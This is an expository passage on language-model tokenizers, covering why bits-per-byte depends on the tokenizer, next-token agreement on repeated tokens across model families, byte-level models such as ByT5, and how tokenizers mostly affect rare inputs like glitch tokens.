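Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this with untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, and so lose log₂ V bits per token. With the 256 byte values as its vocabulary, such a model loses 8 bits per byte. With 24,114 BPE tokens on English web pages, it loses 14.6 bits per token, but each token covers an average of 4.5 bytes, so the loss is 3.24 bits per byte. With about a million tokens, it loses 20 bits per token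 and each token covers 5.1 bytes, which gives 3.93 bits per byte. The results differ because the tokenizers already contain information about which strings are common. The vocabulary size with the lowest loss per byte also varies by language, from 504 tokens for Hindi to 117,360 for Russian.

A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose real text exactly followed one untrained model's probabilities. A measure that gives its best score only to the true probabilities must rank that model above a second untrained model with different predictions. It can score the two models equally only if it gives identical predictions different scores under different tokenizers.

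Bits-per-byte also includes factors that don't affect a test score. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.2 and the wrong options 0.1 in total, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. The correct option contributes log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. Of these, log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 come from the probability of naming any option and 0.58 from the probability of choosing the right one among them. If a new tokenizer doubles both probabilities, the total falls by one bit, but the choice between the options doesn't change. In 49 released models, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that changing the tokenizer mostly changed the part that doesn't affect the choice. This helps explain why bits-per-byte, measured on the text of each test, never had a correlation stronger than −0.30 with the score.

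Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also works on tokenizers, replied that bits-per-byte should be measured on unseen text from the pretraining mixture. On that text it tracked GSM8K scores better, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But on multilingual text, tokenizers with worse bits-per-byte tended to score better on MBPP (+0.36), so the choice of text can reverse the conclusion. Bits-per-byte is still a sound measure of how well a tokenizer and a model together compress a given text.

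### What a model does with a repeated token

Tokenizers are also hard to separate from everything else that related models share. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, gave 19 small open models the same token twice and recorded each model's most likely next token. To compare models with different vocabularies, he used 3,355 strings that are a single token in all of them.

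Models from the same family, such as two sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia, agreed more often than unrelated ones. A shared family raised average agreement by 0.20 and a shared tokenizer by 0.12. Twelve models had another model from their family in the sample, and ten of those were most similar to a member of their own family.

The two figures can't be treated as separate effects, because members of a family usually have the same tokenizer as well as similar training data and the same design. Part of the 0.20 may come from the tokenizer, and part of the 0.12 from family ties. Individual pairs are more informative. Pythia and GPT-Neo have different tokenizers and gave the same next token for 39% of the strings. Mamba and RWKV have Pythia's tokenizer but recurrent designs, and they matched its next token for 35% and 34%, respectively. In these pairs, at least, a common tokenizer didn't make up for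 a different architecture. Small gaps mean little, though, because running the same Pythia model with less precise arithmetic gave the same next token for only 71% of the strings.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads raw bytes needs no learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5 has 259 tokens, the 256 byte values and three special ones. Moving the space in "gün sayısı" by one letter only swaps two of its 13 bytes, whereas a tokenizer with whole words produces a different set of tokens. In the TokSuite experiments, the byte-level model lost 0.04 of its accuracy on misspelled or ungrammatical English, less than any other model. Its average loss over all alterations was 0.22, only slightly less than with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

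Glitch tokens would almost disappear in a model that reads bytes directly. Thirteen byte values never occur in valid UTF-8 text, so the model would learn nothing about them, but they would also never appear in valid input.

The drawback of byte-level models is longer sequences. ByT5 needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, compared with 1.26 for Llama 3.2. In Farsi, the figures are 7.7 and 1.9. Newer byte-level designs, such as Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, reduce computation by pooling bytes into longer segments inside the network. Some of them learn where to divide the text. Two labs with such models would both start from bytes but could still end up with different segments, because each network would learn them from its own data.

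### Rare failures and ordinary ones

The evidence so far suggests that tokenizers mostly affect rare inputs. When Tang and colleagues repaired most of the glitch tokens in their models, the average score on four ordinary benchmarks changed by at most 0.025 percentage points, while average accuracy on questions containing those tokens rose from 45% to 68%. A second model with a different vocabulary could therefore catch some failures on odd identifiers, unusual characters or damaged text, provided that neither lab had borrowed from the other's vocabulary. There is less reason to expect it to catch ordinary reasoning mistakes. Tokenizers may matter more in languages other than English. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a 2025 study in which the tokenizer made little difference to English tasks but a consistent difference to multilingual ones.

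The average scores from TokEval and TokSuite don't show which questions each model missed, so they can't settle whether the tokenizer affects which questions a model gets wrong. The released models could be used to test this directly. TokSuite includes three runs with Llama 3.2's tokenizer that differ only in their seed, so anyone could check whether models with different tokenizers share fewer wrong answers than those three do. Because the models are small, the test would have to use easy questions, and it would not show whether the tokenizer changes which hard problems a frontier model gets wrong.
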